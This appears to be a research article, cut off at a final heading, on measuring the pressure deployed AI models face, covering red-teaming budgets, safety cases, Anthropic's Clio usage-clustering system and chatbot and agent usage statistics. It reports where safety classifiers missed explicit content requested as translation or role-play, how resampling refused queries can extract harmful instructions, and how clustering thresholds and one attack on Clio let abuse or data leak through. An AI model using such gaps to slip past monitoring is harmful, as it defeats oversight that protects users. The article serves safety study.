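# Measuring the pressure that deployed AI models face through privacy-preserving usage analysis

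## What deployment pressure is and why testers want to measure it

Deployment pressure is everything in the real use of an AI model that pushes it towards bad behaviour. It includes the requests people type, the roles they take on or assign to the model, their deliberate attacks, and the number of conversations. The models are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and the software agents that developers build. Developers test these models before release by trying to make them misbehave, but they have seldom known how those attempts compare with what users do later. Privacy-preserving usage analysis is a group of methods for finding out. These methods aim to learn from production traffic, meaning real users' conversations and agent sessions with a released model, without exposing what any one person wrote.

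### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists targeted evaluations and red-teaming among the company's usual pre-release checks. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in the paper behind that announcement, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, that developers across the industry test models with a mix of machine-written prompts, hand-written prompts and real user prompts picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

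Much of this work is elicitation, which means deliberately trying to bring out a behaviour in a model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual techniques for bringing out hidden abilities. Testers write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute says the gains can be comparable to training the model with five to twenty times as much computing power. The elicitation budget is the amount of elicitation done before release.

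Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accept minimum standards for elicitation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, requires their testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant misuse actors, and to match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its tools. A developer can only know that it meets both standards if it has some measure of what attackers and ordinary users do.

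### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is how inclined it is to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks efficiently but hands out responsibilities unfairly because of an age or gender bias. A harder test of scheduling skill would not reveal this bias.

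The same authors put the difference in mathematical form. In standard test theory the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)),

where A scales the peak to 1. Success is now likely only when θ lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The $30 gamble is worth most on average ($15), and a model can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious.

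A single success under the best available prompting shows that a model has a capability, so the tester can stop there. Testing for a propensity has no such stopping point, because a persistent enough tester will often get the bad behaviour eventually. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that repeatedly resampling a query that a model usually refuses can sometimes produce useful instructions for doing harm. The developer therefore needs to know how much pushing it took to get the behaviour, and how often users will push that hard.

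Most published propensity scores do not contain this information. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a typical score averages behaviour over whatever situations the test includes, so a different mix would give a different score. They instead estimate θ itself, and their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But predicting behaviour on a new task also requires its limits L and U, so someone still has to know which tasks a model will be given. They tried the method on only four traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides scoring rubrics and test items for research on more traits.

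Practice is further behind than theory. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a pre-release risk assessment of a coding model, includes three tests of biological knowledge but only one propensity assessment, which covers honesty. The report explains that realistic tests are difficult to build, and it warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow.

### Safety cases and the missing load

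A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Other high-risk industries followed, and AI developers have begun to use it too. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds of argument that developers can make. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. In a control argument, they accept that it could, but rely on outside restraints. In a trustworthiness argument, they also accept that it could, but claim that it will not use this ability harmfully, which is a claim about propensity. As models become more capable, inability arguments become harder to sustain,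 and developers have to rely more on the others.

The natural evidence that a model is trustworthy is that testers tried hard to make it misbehave and failed, but this evidence is weak until somebody defines "hard". An engineer who knows from traffic surveys and vehicle limits that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes can load it with 60 and report a meaningful safety margin of 1.5. For a model's dispositions, the equivalent of the expected load is the pressure the model will face in deployment, which is mostly unmeasured. If a developer reports ten thousand adversarial prompts without a failure, readers can't tell whether that is ten times what the public will attempt in the first week or a tiny fraction of it. The European code requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, but the right size for that margin also depends on the expected pressure.

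Barrett and colleagues point out that car electronics and aircraft software have engineering standards that specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. They found no such standards for the most advanced AI, so each developer had to decide how much assurance was enough. They also calculated that, in a fragment of a safety case with seven components that all had to hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. A claim is unlikely to warrant that much confidence if it rests on tests whose strength relative to deployment pressure is unknown.

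Feakins and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at the point of release. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and not crashing in tests is only one part of the argument for their safety. The objection is fair, and better knowledge of real use would not answer it. Bridge engineers have a theory of steel as well as traffic surveys, but nobody yet has a comparable theory of how training produces dispositions. Until someone does, AI safety cases will depend more on testing than aviation's do, so it matters more that the tests are well calibrated.

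### Four parts of the load

Deployment pressure has four parts, and a test can fall short on any of them while doing well on the rest.

One is the mix of inputs, meaning the subjects, languages, conversation lengths and tools that a model encounters. Test prompts can be much harsher than this mix and still miss problems that occur in it. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's behaviour after release with its results on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For sexual content, 6.7% of the model's test responses were unsafe, about sixty times the rate in real use (about 0.11% of turns). For non-violent wrongdoing, the rate was 0.0% in the tests but 11.4 per 100,000 turns in real use.

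Another part of deployment pressure is the persona, which is either the character a user presents, such as a frightened patient or a security researcher, or the role a user asks the model to play. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) analysed a million conversations with Claude in *Clio* and found a group of people asking the model to act as game master in tabletop role-playing adventures. This use is harmless, but it keeps the model in character for long stretches. Roles matter because instructions can shift a model's dispositions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one pole or the other of each trait, and measured both the shift and its effect on the models' answers.

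Adversarial effort is what people do to try to make the model fail. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford. The European code lists the number, capacity and motivation of such people among the sources of risk. A thousand casual users pasting a copied prompt strain a model very differently from one patient chemist, whose attempts would be lost in a count of all attacks.

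The number of users also matters, and the European code lists it as a source of risk in its own right. A larger population contains more rare personas, more odd combinations of subject and tool, and more skilled attackers, even if the average user stays the same.

### Budgets in different currencies

Developers' testing effort is hard to compare with usage because the two are not measured in a single, shared unit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers, records flexible limits on the amount of text a model may process in cyber tests. For tests on chemical and biological weapons, it records "pass@5" results, which give the model five attempts at each task. Other budgets specify a number of queries or hours of skilled human work.

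These units do not convert at a fixed rate. Suppose that one in every 1,000 queries users send has a 50% chance of producing a bad response, and the rest are safe. A tester who draws 1,000 queries and takes one response to each has about a 39% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who draws 10 queries and takes 100 responses to each also collects 1,000 responses, but has only about a 1% chance, because the dangerous query is probably not among the ten. If every query instead carried the same 1 in 2,000 risk, the two tests would be equally likely to find a failure. Which test is more useful therefore depends on how risk is spread over the queries, and the tester does not know that in advance. If the concern is an attacker who resends one promising prompt a hundred times, the test that takes 100 responses to each query imitates the attack better.

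An hour of skilled red teaming is not equivalent to any particular number of randomly drawn queries, because a good red teamer looks at each response before choosing the next prompt. Estimating risk from hours of effort requires a separate kind of model.

### What a clean test leaves open

The expected number of failures is the number of turns multiplied by the failure rate per turn. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 turns for extremist content from GPT-5.4. At that rate, 100 million turns would contain about 4,600 instances.

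It is less obvious what to conclude from a test with no failures. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure in n queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where each p is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. If a tester draws m samples independently and the average failure rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − p)ᵐ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

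(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives m · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the left side is close to −mp. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/m.

If a developer runs 100,000 samples and finds no failures, the true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 3 in 100,000. Over 100 million conversations, that rate would produce 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure, the developer would need 300 million clean samples, three times as many as the conversations it is trying to predict. Real tests are far smaller. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models. A clean run of 1,000 is compatible with 3 million failures in a billion queries. Developers can't make up that difference by running more samples, so the paper looks for a way to extrapolate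 from small tests to large deployments.

The 3/m rule is also optimistic, because it assumes that testers notice every failure in the sample. For a sample of about 700,000, the rule gives a bound of roughly 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues, who were looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet described, assumed that their automated audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Their detection threshold was about 0.003%, nearly seven times higher. They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a test of 1 million would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing.

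The rule also assumes that samples are independent, but the prompts in a test set are often related. A hundred thousand prompts that a program generates from fifty templates are closer to fifty samples than to a hundred thousand. The rule also doesn't carry over to a different population of queries. Jones and colleagues distinguish the problem of scale, where the test is too small, from distribution shift, where deployment queries are different in kind from the test queries and more dangerous. More samples help with scale, but dealing with distribution shift requires knowing what users send.

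### Why the logs stay closed

Developers hold that knowledge on their own servers, but Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why it has been hard to use. Users tell chatbots sensitive things about their lives and their employers, so reading the logs to understand the product can compromise their privacy. The work is also repetitive and at times distressing for the people who do it. Publication would show competitors who a company's customers are. Finally, there are too many conversations to read. At one a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need more than 2,000 days to read a million.

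Even a developer's own researchers can't use much of its traffic. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their analysis of Claude. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow their data to be used for improving models, and excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and traffic from software that calls the model directly. Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues built, uses a language model to summarise conversations in bulk so that people don't have to read them. Outside researchers still have less to work with. Williams and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence of how a model will behave in production comes from replaying private production data, which only the developers have.

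## How Clio summarises conversations nobody reads

Tamkin and colleagues published the design of Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", in December 2024. They compared it to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for without revealing any individual's searches. Clio sorts real conversations into groups by topic. Analysts look through the groups for uses that nobody expected, whereas a test before release can only check for problems that somebody has thought of. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside institutions design studies for it.

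### Following one conversation

Suppose Marta Novak runs a bakery in a village of 100 people. A flour supplier is threatening to sue her over an unpaid invoice, so she asks Claude to help her reply, and it drafts a letter. She then tells Claude to act as her lawyer and say whether she would win. It answers cautiously, and she asks twice more. The steps that follow are the ones Clio actually uses.

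Clio starts from a random sample, which Anthropic draws in one of two ways. It can pick conversations directly, with equal probability. Or it can pick individual responses by Claude and then keep one per conversation, which makes a chat with forty responses roughly forty times as likely to be included as a chat with one. A model can misbehave in any response, so a long role-play gives it more chances to fail than a quick question does, and only the second method reflects this. Tamkin and colleagues used the first method for their main survey of what people do with Claude, so that survey gives long and short conversations equal weight.

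A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) then reads each conversation and answers questions about it, which the paper calls facets. One facet is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model's instructions are to answer in at most two sentences, leave out names, places and other proper nouns, and assume neither good nor bad faith. For Marta's conversation, the answer might be that the user asked for help replying to a supplier's demand for payment. Another facet is the conversation's language. Ordinary code computes simple facets, such as the number of turns.

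None of these facets records that Marta cast Claude as a lawyer or that she kept pushing when it hedged. Clio can measure how often users do these things, but only if an analyst writes a facet for them before the run.

The next step groups similar conversations. A second model turns each one-line summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, which works as a position in space. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions. An algorithm called k-means then places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. It is looking for centres that make the total squared distance

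Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the position of conversation i and cᵢ is the centre nearest to it. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the sample, and it can run to many thousands. They describe conversations as a continuum without natural gaps, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

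A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 random summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Marta's conversation might be placed in a cluster named "Draft replies to payment demands and invoice disputes".

Thousands of clusters are too many to look through, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio embeds the cluster names and splits them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list might not fit into the model's input. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent, and renames each parent to suit what it received. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level:

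nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)),

where nₗ is the number of clusters at level l and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is 0.01^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100.

Analysts can browse the result as a tree or as a map with similar clusters close together. They can colour the map by another facet, for example to show where Claude refused most often or which subjects are most common in Spanish. They can zoom in as far as the cluster about invoice disputes, but they can't open Marta's chat.

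The conversations in the main survey date from 17 to 24 October 2024. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, education more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Tamkin and colleagues also found small clusters about dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry". The last is a well-known trick question for language models, so some users were evidently testing the model. These shares are now two years old and are a poor guide to how people use Claude today, but later work such as *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) reused the method to match conversations to occupations.

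### Four layers of privacy

Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. The name of Marta's village would therefore count, even if her own name did not appear.

The first layer of protection is the instruction to leave private details out of each summary. The second is the aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts and conversations that a cluster needs. If the village's name got into the summaries of Marta's chats, Clio would still drop a cluster that consisted only of those chats. The third is a separate instruction to the model that writes the cluster descriptions, which also tells it to omit private information. Finally, another prompted model, the auditor, scores each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio drops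 clusters that score below 3. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow it down to a few thousand people.

These layers are heuristics, meaning that they usually work but nobody has proved that they must. The best-known formal alternative is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes what is published. In its basic form it requires that

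Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set S of possible outputs. M is the publishing method, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. It is fairly easy to achieve for a table of counts, because the publisher can add random noise to every number. Tamkin and colleagues argue that it is difficult for Clio, which produces rich descriptions in prose. They built several imperfect barriers instead and measured how much got through.

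This reason has since weakened. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that summarises chatbot queries with a formal end-to-end privacy guarantee. It has a language model extract keywords, then uses differentially private methods to cluster the queries and release the keyword counts. Heuristics also give no protection against attacks that their designers did not test. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from a local copy of Clio by planting chats in it.

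Tamkin and colleagues withhold their values of k to make it harder for abusers to work out how large a campaign can grow before it forms its own cluster. They also give no figures for the aggregation thresholds. Without these numbers, outside readers can't calculate how common a behaviour has to be before Clio would report it.

### Checking the summaries

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on chats written by Claude, so that they would already know the subjects. They picked 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and theological questions, had Claude divide each into narrower subjects, and generated 19,476 chats spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7%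 in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

This was a fairly easy test. Investment and theology are easier to tell apart than neighbouring clusters in a real run, and synthetic chats are probably tidier than people's. Accuracy fell from 94% to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats, which covered 18 categories of unethical or dangerous subjects. This is the kind of material that matters most for measuring pressure. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the synthetic chats worse, and partly to overlapping categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

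They also checked each step by hand on real data:

| Step | What people checked | Ordinary chats | Chats flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 conversations | 93% accurate | 98% accurate |
| Cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% accurate | 96% accurate |
| Titles of broader categories | 183 categories | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |

About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. The summaries did worst on long conversations about several subjects, where they sometimes left out requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. This bias helps with finding misuse, but it makes a mixed conversation look more hostile than it was.

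*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* offers some reassurance about broad questions, such as which occupations use Claude most. For these at least, assigning whole clusters to occupational tasks gave results similar to those from classifying conversations one at a time.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), however, the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to facets about a conversation's topic. Nobody had validated facets that ask the model to judge Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Such facets can give very misleading results if they force an answer. For example, a model asked what Claude did wrong will find something in every conversation, including those where Claude behaved well. Anthropic advises including a "nothing notable" option or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier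 has flagged.

For the privacy test, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor at three points in the pipeline. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the individual summaries. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower. To check the auditor, they gave it 1,237 cluster descriptions, having added invented private details to about half of them. It classified 98% correctly.

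The result is good, but the test was small. The main text describes a sample of 5,000 conversations, while a table in the appendix lists 25,000. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper's cost estimate assumes, the smaller sample would produce only about 50 clusters. By the 3/m rule, finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a leak rate of up to 6%. With the larger sample, the bound would be 1.2%. The test also used the same kind of auditor that Clio uses for filtering, so any identifying detail the auditor doesn't recognise would go undetected in both the filtering and the test.

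Clio costs little to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate $48.81 for 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, including $45 for the small model to process every conversation. At the same rate, a million conversations would cost about $490.

### A second version for catching abuse

Anthropic also uses a version of Clio to enforce its rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that this version's results can be traced back to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Tamkin and colleagues add that it omits the aggregation thresholds and the auditor. It also covers some of the traffic from software that calls Claude directly, which the published research leaves out. Some customers are exempt, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their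 data.

The safety version can find abuse that is invisible in any single conversation. In late September 2024, Tamkin and colleagues report, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines. Each conversation was a request for keywords that broke no rule. But Clio grouped them into one large cluster in which many accounts were asking about the same subject, and Anthropic removed the accounts after investigating. Another cluster led to accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third investigation, Anthropic found people reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught some attempts at abuse whose wording varied enough to get past a search for matching text.

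Pre-release tests rarely include pressure of this kind. A red teamer who sent Claude one of the keyword requests would get a correct, harmless answer. The harm came from thousands of such answers together, so testing single responses would have missed it, no matter how many were sampled.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company had red-teamed this ability but did not think it could anticipate every problem, so after the launch it had Claude pick out conversations in which the model was operating a computer, and ran Clio on those. The safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. This is close to the comparison testers need between what they tried before release and what users did afterwards, but the paper gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how much the red team had missed.

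For the 2024 US election, Claude first judged whether each conversation related, even loosely, to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered those that did. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across the company's products that year, and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. About two-thirds of the election conversations asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. The company took about 100 enforcement actions worldwide over the year, mostly for ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, rather than for the mass disinformation and impersonation of officials that it had also worried about. Before the election, it had put Claude through more than a dozen rounds of testing with outside experts.

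Figures like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of US use of Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, in one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day, a few weeks later. A tester who had copied the earlier week's mix of conversations would have given elections about a tenth of the weight they needed on Election Day.

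### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

Anthropic also runs safety classifiers, programs that flag individual conversations for breaking its rules. Counting their flags would be an obvious way to measure adversarial effort, so it matters how much the classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from late October and early November 2024 and had Claude give each a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (for example, an explicit threat). On a sample of 200 conversations, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

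The two measures correlated at r = 0.71 across clusters, so they shared about half of their variation (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Agreement on single conversations was probably lower, because averaging over a cluster removes much of the noise.

The disagreements included job seekers' requests for help with their CVs, which the classifiers flagged too often, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. The classifiers also flagged innocent programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", but only 31% in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

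If every conversation in the role-play cluster broke the rules, a count of flags would understate that kind of pressure by a factor of about three. The real shortfall is probably smaller, since a cluster's title doesn't fit all its conversations equally well. Tamkin and colleagues also treat the concern scores as correct in this comparison, although another model produced them. An undercount is still plausible, because fiction and translation both make a request less direct, and the classifiers were weaker on both. Claude may have refused requests that the classifiers missed, but a refused attempt counts as much as a successful one when measuring pressure.

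### Absence, intent and rare cases

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge Clio's limits, some of which directly affect measuring pressure. First, Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Summaries may omit it, clusters may obscure it under a general name, and people who want to avoid detection may succeed. Nobody knows what share of an undescribed behaviour Clio would miss, so the 3/m rule does not apply, and finding no cluster for the behaviour gives no upper bound on how often it occurs.

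Clio also can't determine a user's intent. A student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, and Clio would summarise both conversations the same way. Somebody with a harmful plan may split it into innocent-looking requests to different companies' models. Clio can count requests of a certain kind, but it can't measure adversarial effort, which depends on who is making them and why. It also can't track what happens after a conversation ends, including whether anybody used the answer.

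Even when Clio finds harmful behaviour, the size of a cluster is a poor measure of how common that behaviour is. Anthropic now warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that a small change in how Claude words its summaries can split one subject into several. The prompts also slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm. This helps find problems, but it means a cluster's name tends to reflect its worst members. Ordinary agreement with a user can end up under "uncritical sycophancy". To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends asking a question with fixed answers about every conversation and counting the results, using clusters only to show what each category contains.

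Clio's most important limitation for safety is that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. In the paper's cost example, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters of about 100 each. A behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would appear twice in that sample. Clio would put those two conversations in the nearest clusters, whose names would describe the other conversations in them. Clusters can also be much larger. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports a run on about 250,000 conversations that produced 844 lowest-level clusters across 17 facets, or about 50 clusters per facet with an average of 5,000 conversations each.

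In the research version, the aggregation threshold removes some of the most important cases by design. A chemist might spend a month trying to get dangerous instructions out of Claude in a hundred separate chats. The chats might be similar enough to form a cluster, but Clio would discard it because they all came from one account. The safety version would keep the cluster, but its results stay inside Anthropic.

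Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of clustering, but they are still limited by how many relevant conversations the sample contains. In its analysis before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic found that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules. In a sample of 250,000, that is five conversations. By the usual formula for rare events, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of that estimate to more than twice as high. A larger sample would narrow the range at little cost. For open-ended clusters, though, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies to protect privacy, which will make rare behaviour even harder for outside researchers to detect.

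## What people bring to ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of what people use their chatbots for. As in Clio, a language model labels the conversations. These counts are the main public evidence about the mix of inputs, and they look very different for the two chatbots.

### What the companies counted

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economic researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, tracks use of the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. Deming writes on the blog forklightning that GPT-5 labelled each message by whether it was for work, what it was about, what the user wanted, how satisfied the user was, and which common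 job tasks it resembled.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper in Anthropic's Economic Index series, covers more than four million Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. For the main count, the researchers ran Clio on a million conversations from free and Pro accounts. They matched each conversation to the closest of nearly 20,000 work tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Because that is too many tasks to choose from at once, they had Clio arrange them in a tree and work down it one branch at a time. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues, they also reported their aggregation threshold. They examined a task only if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so any use that appeared in fewer than 15 of the million conversations would be excluded.

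Later editions measure use more directly. For Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), which uses data from November 2025, Claude assessed the purpose, complexity and success of conversations, and how much autonomy users gave Claude. In Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), which covers 5 to 12 February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A test set built around the most common tasks would therefore have covered a shrinking share of use. The newest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and added a label for what Claude produced, such as an explanation or an app.

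The table compares the ChatGPT study with the first and newest Claude counts. The last column covers ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A dash means the main results don't include that figure.

| Use | ChatGPT, to mid-2025 | Claude.ai, winter 2024–25 | Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside work | over 70% | – | 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends (personal use) |
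| Coding | 4.2% | 37.2% (computing and mathematical occupations) | about a sixth (code and technical work) |
| Writing | about a quarter | 10.3% (arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations) | about a third (documents and other written work) |
| Personal advice | 1.9% (relationships and personal reflection) | – | 11% (guidance of all kinds) |
| Role-play | 0.4% (including games) | – | – |

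The rows aren't exactly comparable because each study measured something different. The first Claude paper sorted conversations by occupational task, regardless of the user's own job. Someone who wanted personal diet advice could be counted under dietitians' work, and role-play doesn't fit naturally into a list of occupational tasks. The June 2026 report sorted conversations by what Claude produced, so the lower figure for coding does not show that people had stopped using Claude to program. Many of them were probably programming in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which that column leaves out.

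The share of each use also depends on the unit counted. Chatterji and colleagues labelled messages, while Anthropic labelled whole conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) collected chat histories from 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini and split the longer ones wherever the topic changed. This produced about 395,000 conversations from 1.1 million prompts, an average of fewer than three prompts each. Counting by the amount of text would change the shares again. Anthropic found that in work conversations with Claude, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Testers who care about failures per response or per action therefore need different shares from testers who care about failures per conversation.

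The mix also changes with the time and date. At weekends, Claude's users shift from business letters and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. They ask for help with sleep most often at around 5 a.m. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

### Agents get fewer prompts and more freedom

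An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Its inputs differ from a chatbot's even when the job is the same. In the June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. Almost everything else the agent read must have come from files, web pages, programs or its own earlier work, and the topic of the opening request describes little of this material.

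Anthropic also had Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much autonomy people gave it. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the difference came from people giving Claude more autonomy on the same kinds of tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. A tester who matched only the task mix would miss most of this difference.

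Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks more closely at how people supervise agents. It measures a turn from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. That figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users gave Claude shorter jobs. A test of typical tasks would contain hardly any turns that long.

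People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. A pre-release test in which a person approves every action therefore resembles a beginner's session more than an experienced user's.

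Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to the model. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. A human appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

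These numbers have two weaknesses as a measure of pressure. Anthropic cannot reliably link calls into sessions, so it can't see an agent's behavior become risky gradually over many steps. It also suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from other people's tests. The group with the highest average risk involved hiding code that steals access keys inside what looked like ordinary software features. A developer that based its own tests on that group might be copying someone else's tests rather than a real attack.

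The measurements are also almost a year old, and heavy users' usage has changed since then. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic is an extreme case, but at that ratio people cannot notice every bad action, let alone interrupt it.

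### Other people's logs show other people

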